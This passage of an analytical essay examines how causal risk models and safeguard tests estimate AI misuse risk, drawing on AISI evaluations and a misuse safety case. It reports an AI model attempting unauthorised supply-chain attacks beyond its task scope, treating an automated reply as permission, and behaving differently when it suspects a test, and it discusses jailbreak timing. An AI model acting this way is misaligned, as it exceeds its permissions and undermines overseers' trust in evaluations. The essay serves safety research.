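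Even the surgical answer does not give the effect of buying a filter, because no company can buy one that is certain to work well. As with the monitor in the alarm example, the network needs a separate node for which filter the company has installed. Suppose that a new product works well against 60% of highly convincing campaigns and 90% of ordinary ones. Replacing the old filter with it would lower the risk from 13.4% to 10.2%. That is a reduction of 24%, much smaller than the 83% that a company might read off the screen as the benefit of better filtering.

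Other parents could make the filter look worse than it is, as exposure did for the strict safeguard. This would happen if companies that attract more phishing buy stronger filters. The direction of the error depends on which arrows the analyst draws, so users cannot correct for it with a rule of thumb.

The evidence that Jackson and colleagues collect also differs in how well it supports a causal arc. They cite a test in which 54% of recipients clicked on automated, personalised phishing emails, compared with 54% for emails written by human experts and 12% for traditional phishing. Because the researchers chose the type of email, this comparison can support an arc from AI writing to clicks if the recipients are otherwise alike. Jackson and colleagues also report that recorded phishing attacks rose by 311% between the second quarter of 2020 and the second quarter of 2025. This figure could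 help to set a current attack rate, but many things besides AI changed in those five years.

### Different questions and missing validation

The workshop's participants mostly expected the field to need several models, because governance questions differ. Jackson and colleagues explain that a model for deciding whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold should clearly represent what happens near the threshold, whereas a model for comparing mitigations has to accurately represent the causal pathways through which they work. This fits the distinction between observing and setting. Judging from test results whether a new system is too dangerous involves observing, while choosing which safeguard to add involves setting, and a model that is good for the first task may be bad for the second.

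They also report that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose an attack has five steps, and an AI system gives attackers an 80% chance of success at each step if its hacking ability is high and 20% if it is low. If the two levels are equally likely, each step succeeds half the time. Multiplying the five rates gives the attack a 3.1% chance of success, but the real chance is 16.4%, because a capable system helps at every step. Murray and colleagues avoid part of this error by estimating the steps at stated levels of benchmark performance. Representing every dependence separately soon becomes laborious, since five parameters form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

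Nobody has been able to validate these models against outcomes. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened, and records of near misses are poor. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking whether the results stay stable when inputs change, but acknowledge that a stable model can still be wrong. A network that conditions where it should intervene could pass this check, because confounding does not make results unstable.

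Comparing forecasts with outcomes would also not show whether a network correctly predicts the effect of mandating a safeguard, because networks with opposite arrows can forecast equally well but imply different effects. The workshop's proposal to validate parts of a model with randomised trials is more promising for safeguards, provided the trials randomise the safeguard itself.

### Can rough models still rank safeguards?

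Modellers have a reasonable defence against many of these criticisms. Jackson and colleagues point out that two models may disagree about the expected yearly damage and still agree that one intervention is better than another, which may be all a decision maker needs. They think setting thresholds may require cautious upper estimates, while directional estimates may be good enough for choosing priorities. This seems to conflict with their statement that comparing mitigations requires accurate causal pathways. Both claims can be true if the errors affect all the safeguards in the same way.

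A test with the earlier formula shows when they do. For a safeguard that changes risk by the same factor for everyone, the observed ratio is the true ratio multiplied by users' baseline risk relative to that of non-users. If this relative risk is the same for two safeguards, the observed ratios keep the right order, however wrong they are individually. The order reverses when the relative risks differ by a larger factor than the true effects do, in the opposite direction. Here is a case with invented numbers:

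| Safeguard | True ratio of harm | Users' baseline risk relative to non-users' | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

Safeguard A halves the risk and B reduces it by only a tenth, but B looks slightly better because users of A are somewhat more exposed than other organisations and users of B are somewhat more careful. This confounding is modest, and specialised security tools and general good-practice measures could easily differ in this way.

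If confounders change baseline risk by a factor of at most k, the observed risk ratio for each safeguard could be too high or too low by up to that factor. The observed order of two safeguards is therefore certain to be right only if their ratios differ by a factor of more than k², which is four when confounders at most double the risk. A model may correctly rank a very effective safeguard above a useless one, but confounding could reverse the order of safeguards with similar effects.

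Treating dependent failures as independent can reverse a ranking too, even without confounding. Suppose that a developer already has the monitor from the earlier example, which misses 40% of skilled attackers and 1% of others, and wants to add one more safeguard. The candidates are the filter and a limit on long automated runs, which skilled attackers rely on more than others do:

| Added safeguard | Skilled attackers missed | Others missed | All attempts stopped | Cut in successful attacks |
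|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 50% | 2% | 93% | 59% |
| Limit on long runs | 20% | 80% | 26% | 69% |

A model that treats the safeguards' failures as independent ranks them by the share of attempts they stop, which puts the filter well ahead. But the limit is better because it stops the attackers the monitor tends to miss.

Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models and placing more confidence in results on which the models agree. This helps when the models have different errors. If they all draw on the same incident records, or on experts who have the same well-known users in mind, their results may agree because they share a confounder. Averaging the models with weights for predictive skill, as weather forecasters do, may not help either, because models that fit observed data equally well would get similar weights even if their arrows pointed in opposite directions.

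Modellers can still defend a ranking by testing whether it holds when they change the network. They could add the most plausible common causes, such as attackers' skill and developers' carefulness, compute each safeguard's effect by graph surgery, and vary the strength of the new arrows within a range that experts accept. If safeguard A stays ahead of B throughout that range, the rough model supports choosing A. If the order changes, the modellers should report the two safeguards as unranked and identify the arrow responsible, since better evidence about that arrow would help most.

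## What do tests of AI safeguards show about their effect on risk?

Developers and outside testers publish several kinds of evidence about AI safeguards, each estimating a different quantity. Only some of this evidence can be used in a risk network to estimate the effect of setting a safeguard.

| Evidence | What it estimates | What a risk estimate still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked requests or banned accounts | Attempts multiplied by the share stopped | The attempts that got through |
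| Tests with the safeguard off | Harm with the safeguard set off, in the test | The same test with the safeguard on |
| Tests with the safeguard on and off | The safeguard effect, in the test | Real attackers and real conditions |
| Trials that give or withhold AI access at random | The most that blocking access could achieve | How much a real safeguard blocks |
| Time that testers need to get past a safeguard | The effort it costs an attacker | How long attackers persist |

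### Counts of blocked requests

The number of requests a filter blocks doesn't show what share of them it stops. Suppose a developer reports that its filter blocked 9,000 dangerous requests last month. If people made 10,000 such requests, the filter stopped 90% and let 1,000 through. If they made 90,000, it stopped 10% and let 81,000 through. The count also doubles if twice as many people try and the filter works no better, and it may fall after an improvement because some people give up. Counts of banned accounts share these problems, and one persistent person can also open several accounts.

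The developer could estimate the missing number by having reviewers check a random sample of the requests that the filter allowed. If one in 10,000 sampled requests is dangerous and the filter allowed ten million, about 1,000 dangerous requests got through, which would mean the filter stopped 90% of all dangerous requests. But reviewers are likely to miss the same well-disguised requests that the filter missed, and the people who write those may be the most dangerous.

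Results on a fixed set of test requests don't depend on how many people try to misuse the system. But testers can use them to measure a safeguard's effect only if they run the same AI system with the safeguard on and off. A new system may refuse more of the requests than its predecessor because of a better filter, different training or both.

### Tests with the safeguard off

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, often switches off a developer's safeguards during testing. In its account of a security incident during its own testing in July 2026, AISI explains that disabling the filters brings out a system's underlying capabilities, and that these conditions do not reflect how the public accesses the system. This is sensible for measuring what a system can do, because a low score with the filters on could mean either that the system is incapable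 or that the filters work well.

One such test concerned GPT-6 Astra, a language model that OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *path to astra* distinguishes two routes to severe cyber harm: malicious people using the model, and the model itself taking unauthorised actions. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) studied the second route for AISI in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*. They gave the model difficult security exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. They tested whether the model would attack software projects outside the exercise by trying to get malicious code into a program that other people rely on. Other language models simulated the surroundings, so nothing real was at risk.

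GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver such code in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5, which was tested on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model could finish, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

AISI ran all of these tests with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, so they estimate P(H | do(S = off)) in the simulation but not P(H | do(S = on)). If the safeguards never provoke an attack, turning them on could prevent none, some or all of the attacks in those 29% of runs. Souly and colleagues think the safeguards would likely have blocked much of the behaviour, but did not test this. The difference between 29% and 6% compares two models without their safeguards, so it doesn't measure the effect of either model's safeguards. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not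 to* (2026), AISI also warned that isolating and monitoring such models may become less reliable as the models get better at escaping and harder to oversee. The effect of a safeguard on one model may therefore not carry over to the next.

A later AISI test left out safeguards on both sides. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The simulated company had no security staff to respond to alarms, and one of the usual protections for Windows passwords was off for technical reasons. The test is strong evidence about what the models can do against that network, but it can't show which of the missing safeguards would have stopped them, because the safeguards were the same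 in every run. Adding runs with the developer's filters on would probably be cheap, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168.

### One sentence, added and left out

Souly and colleagues made one comparison of the kind needed to show a safeguard's effect. Their standard instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope, and a second version added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The model tried to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs without this sentence and 4 of 49 runs with it. The researchers chose which runs got the sentence and used the same scenarios for both versions, so this was an intervention, and it reduced the rate of attempts by 84%.

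A standard calculation that treats the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 58% to 94% for the reduction. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the runs came from only ten scenarios, each run about five times. The researchers also chose these ten because they produced the most out-of-scope behaviour in early testing. The starting rate across all the scenarios was 29%, and an analyst who applied the 84% reduction to that rate would be assuming that the sentence works equally well in milder situations.

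Another safeguard to test is a person who can refuse permission. In the transcripts from the same ten scenarios, the model asked for permission in 82% of runs. It always got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated that reply as permission. Researchers could have a person refuse in half of the runs, chosen at random, and compare the rates of attack.

Some safeguards can also stop working after the developer has applied them. In October 2026, AISI summarised a study of filtering dangerous material out of the training data for protein models whose parameters anyone can download. According to the summary, filtering was effective and selective but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training by a user). A network for such a model needs one node for whether the developer filtered the data and another for whether the model still lacks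 the dangerous ability when somebody uses it.

### A randomised trial of AI help in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the best public experiment on AI and laboratory skills, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

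Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to more than twice as likely. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it. With rates as low as those observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

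After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the procedures, reaching 21 of the 22 recorded steps more often than people without it. The evidence therefore leans towards a modest benefit, but does not rule out that AI gave no benefit.

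The trial randomised access to AI models with their safety classifiers off. Neither group used a safeguarded model, so the trial cannot estimate a safeguard's effect, but it helps to bound it. A perfect safeguard would leave novices with the same success rate as the internet group, so if AI multiplies success by 1.42, perfect blocking would cut success by 1 − 1/1.42, or about 30%. The cut would be 62% at the top of the interval. At the bottom, blocking would raise success by 35%, because the AI would have been misleading people. For the whole core sequence, the modelled estimate is 1.32, so blocking could cut success by at most about 24%.

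These limits apply to a novice's chance of success on each attempt. AI might also lead more people to try, in which case a safeguard would prevent some attempts altogether. The limits are also specific to models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks of the study. Newer models may give more help, which would raise the most that a safeguard could achieve. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announces AISI's first trends report, states without such qualifications that AI systems help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that was previously out of their reach. But it does not say how many would have succeeded without AI.

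To measure a safeguard's effect directly, researchers would need to compare people using the safeguarded model with people using the same model unprotected. Suppose 7.5% of people would succeed with the unprotected model and 5.3% with a perfectly protected one, a reduction of about 30%. A trial would need roughly 1,900 people in each group to have the usual 80% chance of detecting this difference. Measuring progress through the steps would take fewer people, but analysts would then have to show how progress relates to harm.

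The same paper also contains two comparisons that randomisation does not protect from confounding. Within the AI group, people who used the models more did not succeed significantly more often at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relation between use and success. But people chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked for more help, which could hide a benefit.

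The other comparison includes only people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. Among them, 79.7% of the AI group and 62.5% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a statistically significant difference. Among everyone randomised, the rates were 68.8% and 55.3%, and the difference was not quite significant. AI could have influenced who attended, so the comparison restricted by attendance may adjust for a consequence of the treatment. The bias is probably small because 64 people in each group met the attendance requirement.

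### Models that suspect a test

Test results are useful for a risk network only if a model behaves in a test roughly as it would in use. Some models recognise signs of a test and mention them in their reasoning, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Transformer, a publication on AI, described GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated and raised the concern that the model might behave well only to pass. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. That absence should be interpreted alongside the findings on evaluation awareness, among other things.

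To measure how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, researchers have to change that suspicion themselves. Comparing runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't is not enough, because the scenarios may also differ. Suppose the model mentions a test in 40% of runs, and misbehaves in 2% of those and 10% of the others, or 6.8% overall. If suspicion accounts for the whole difference, removing it would raise the overall rate to 10%. But scenarios that look artificial may also offer less temptation to misbehave. If this confounder accounts for the whole difference, removing the suspicion would leave the rate at 6.8%.

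*Value Leakage* (2026) examines how far language models' values bias their answers in a task about donations, and reports both a correlation and an intervention. Runs in which a model mentioned being evaluated showed somewhat less bias. When the researchers put a note before every prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, bias fell greatly in almost all of the models they tried.

One possible reason is that a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Its statements are then an imperfect measure of its awareness, and such errors usually weaken a correlation. The note may also do more than change awareness, for example by prompting the model to answer more carefully. Researchers could separate these two effects by giving some runs a note that asks for care but does not mention a test.

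*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) shows a wider gap between correlation and intervention. In each of six language models, the researchers found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance. The pattern hardly predicted which answers would mention a test, with correlations all below 0.19. Yet when the researchers shifted a model's internal activity toward the test side of the pattern while it was writing, mentions of testing increased by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3.

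The intervention can have a clear effect even though the correlation is weak. At least 93.9% of each model's ordinary answers scored zero, which left little variation to predict. The intervention may also have pushed the models into states that seldom occur on their own, much like forcing an alarm to sound in every session. At high strengths, some models produced empty or garbled answers. The experiment measured only what models say about being tested, so it doesn't show whether they behave more safely.

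*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) suggests that sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, may be a common cause of evaluation awareness and good behaviour in tests. In the open model GPT-OSS-20b, intervening on internal features associated with sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as intervening on features associated with scheming. If sycophancy makes a model both quicker to notice tests and better behaved in them, some of the correlation between awareness and good behaviour is due to confounding.

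Awareness can also make behaviour worse. In AISI's test, GPT-6 Astra sometimes justified an attack by saying that its target was simulated. Souly and colleagues think that this may have caused some of the attacks, but they also raise the possibility that the model used the simulation as an excuse. It once called a 64-character string fake, saying the string was 63 characters long. If the model mentions a simulation because it is already inclined to attack, making the simulation more realistic would not prevent the attack. The researchers could test this by planting obvious flaws in a random half of the simulations and comparing how often the model attacks in each half.

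A model may suspect a test whether the safeguard is on or off, so switching the safeguard on and off does not remove the effect of suspicion. If suspicion halves misbehaviour in both cases, the ratio between them is still right, but the difference in percentage points is half of what it would be in use. If suspicion prevents nearly all misbehaviour, there is little left for the safeguard to prevent in the test. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on an advanced model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

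### Why stopping 97% of attempts is not a 97% cut in harm

For safeguards against human attackers, the next problem is to get from a test to the people who would attack in practice. An invented example shows how much the mix of attackers matters:

| Attacker | Share of attempts | Probability of getting past the safeguard | Probability of severe harm once past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 95% | 1% | 0.1% |
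| Expert | 5% | 40% | 5% |

The safeguard stops 97% of 100,000 attempts, letting through 950 by casual attackers and 2,000 by experts. Without it, every attempt would get through, and attackers would cause severe harm 345 times, with casual attackers responsible for 95 and experts for 250. With it, casual attackers cause severe harm about once and experts 100 times, a reduction of 71%.

The headline figure weights attackers by how often they try, but the effect on harm weights them by how much harm they would do:

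cut in harm = sum over attacker types of (share of harm without the safeguard) × (share of attempts stopped)

Experts account for 72% of the harm without the safeguard and casual attackers for 28%, so the safeguard cuts the harm by 0.72 × 60% + 0.28 × 99%, or 71%. The formula assumes that attackers who are stopped do no harm by other means, and that those who get through are as dangerous as they would have been without the safeguard.

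In the network, attacker type and the safeguard are both root nodes, with arrows to a node for whether an attempt gets through. Tests supply the probability table for that node. The safeguard would stop 99% of attempts in a test that uses only casual requests and 60% in a test that uses only experts. Each figure is correct for one row of the table, but neither is the safeguard's overall effect, which depends on the mix of attackers. That mix has to come from other evidence, such as investigations of past attacks. If experts make 1% of attempts, the safeguard cuts harm by 86%, and if they make 20%, it cuts harm by 63%. An analyst who is unsure of the mix should report that range.

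Two improvements that result in the same share of attempts being stopped can also differ greatly in how much they reduce harm. Suppose the developer makes the safeguard ten times harder for casual attackers to pass. It now stops 98% of all attempts and still cuts harm by 71%. If the developer instead halves the experts' chance of getting through, the safeguard again stops 98% of attempts but cuts harm by 85%.

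### From red-team hours to a risk estimate

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a hypothetical developer could build one from red-team results. The case concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm in one particular way. Instead of counting stopped requests, the method measures how much time the safeguards cost:

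1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests.
2. A paid red team tries to get answers from the safeguarded system. The developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes.
3. A separate test estimates how much time account bans add, and the developer adds this to the red team's times.
4. Experts estimate how many attempts novices make each year, how long they persist, how likely they are to succeed after a given time, and how much damage a success does.
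5. The developer calculates the risk with no AI assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one.

As in the cyberattack models, the developer multiplies attempts per year by the probability of success and the damage per success. The probability is an average over how long people persist, and the red team's result enters through a shift in time:

P(success by time w + e, protected) = P(success by time w, unprotected)

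Here w is the time someone needs to make a given number of requests to the unprotected assistant, and e is the extra time spent getting past the safeguards for those requests. The paper's printed formula for the risk with no AI uses the success curve for the unprotected assistant. This is apparently a misprint, because it would make the protected assistant look safer than having no assistant.

The method compares the same novices under three conditions the developer could choose among. The safeguard is a root node that the developer sets, so users' characteristics do not confound the comparison. The method also avoids the problem with blocked-request counts, because attempts per year are a separate input.

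The time a red team needs to break a safeguard is not enough, however, to estimate how much the safeguard reduces risk. According to the UK government's announcement, the time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Suppose it rose from 10 minutes to 400, novices work for 240 hours on average, and their chance of success grows in proportion to the time they spend on productive work. If one jailbreak is enough for the whole project, finding it takes less than 3% of their time, and the safeguard cuts successes by about 3%. If the developer repairs the weakness so quickly that novices need another 400 minutes for every eight hours of productive work, the safeguard cuts successes by 45%. The same 40-fold improvement could therefore reduce risk very little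 or a good deal, depending on how quickly developers find and repair weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues include rapid repair among their safeguards, and it may matter more than the few hours needed to find the first jailbreak.

The safety case limits the risk that the assistant adds to a world without it, whereas the safeguard effect compares the assistant with and without safeguards. Suppose that attempts succeed 1% of the time with no AI, 3% with an unprotected assistant and 1.5% with a protected one. The safeguards halve the chance of success and remove three quarters of the risk that the unprotected assistant would add, but the protected assistant still adds half a percentage point. A developer could report any of these figures but would need to say which comparison it made.

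Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all the assumptions cautious. For example, the model assumes a fixed number of attempts, so it leaves out people whom the safeguards deter and people whom the assistant encourages. It also assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order whether or not the assistant is protected. The red team should be more skilled than the novices it represents, so that its times underestimate how long the novices would need.

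This caution is appropriate when claiming that risk is below a limit, but it may not be when claiming how much the safeguards help. If experts triple the estimated chance of success with the unprotected assistant as a precaution, the calculated risk triples with and without safeguards, and so does the number of disasters the safeguards appear to prevent. A cautious estimate of the benefit therefore requires low estimates of the unprotected risk.

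The case also depends on the system behaving in the evaluation as it will in use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. The findings on GPT-6 Astra weaken that argument for 2026 models. They also argued that any hidden aims a model had would be unlikely to include helping novices cause this kind of harm, and this argument still has some force.

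Because safeguards can fail after release, the developer in the example keeps the red team working and promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In one simulation with illustrative numbers, risk passes the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appears, which leaves time to respond. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people attempt misuse. If news of the jailbreak led more people to try, risk would pass the limit sooner. Clymer and colleagues call the calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and say that this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can cause serious harm.
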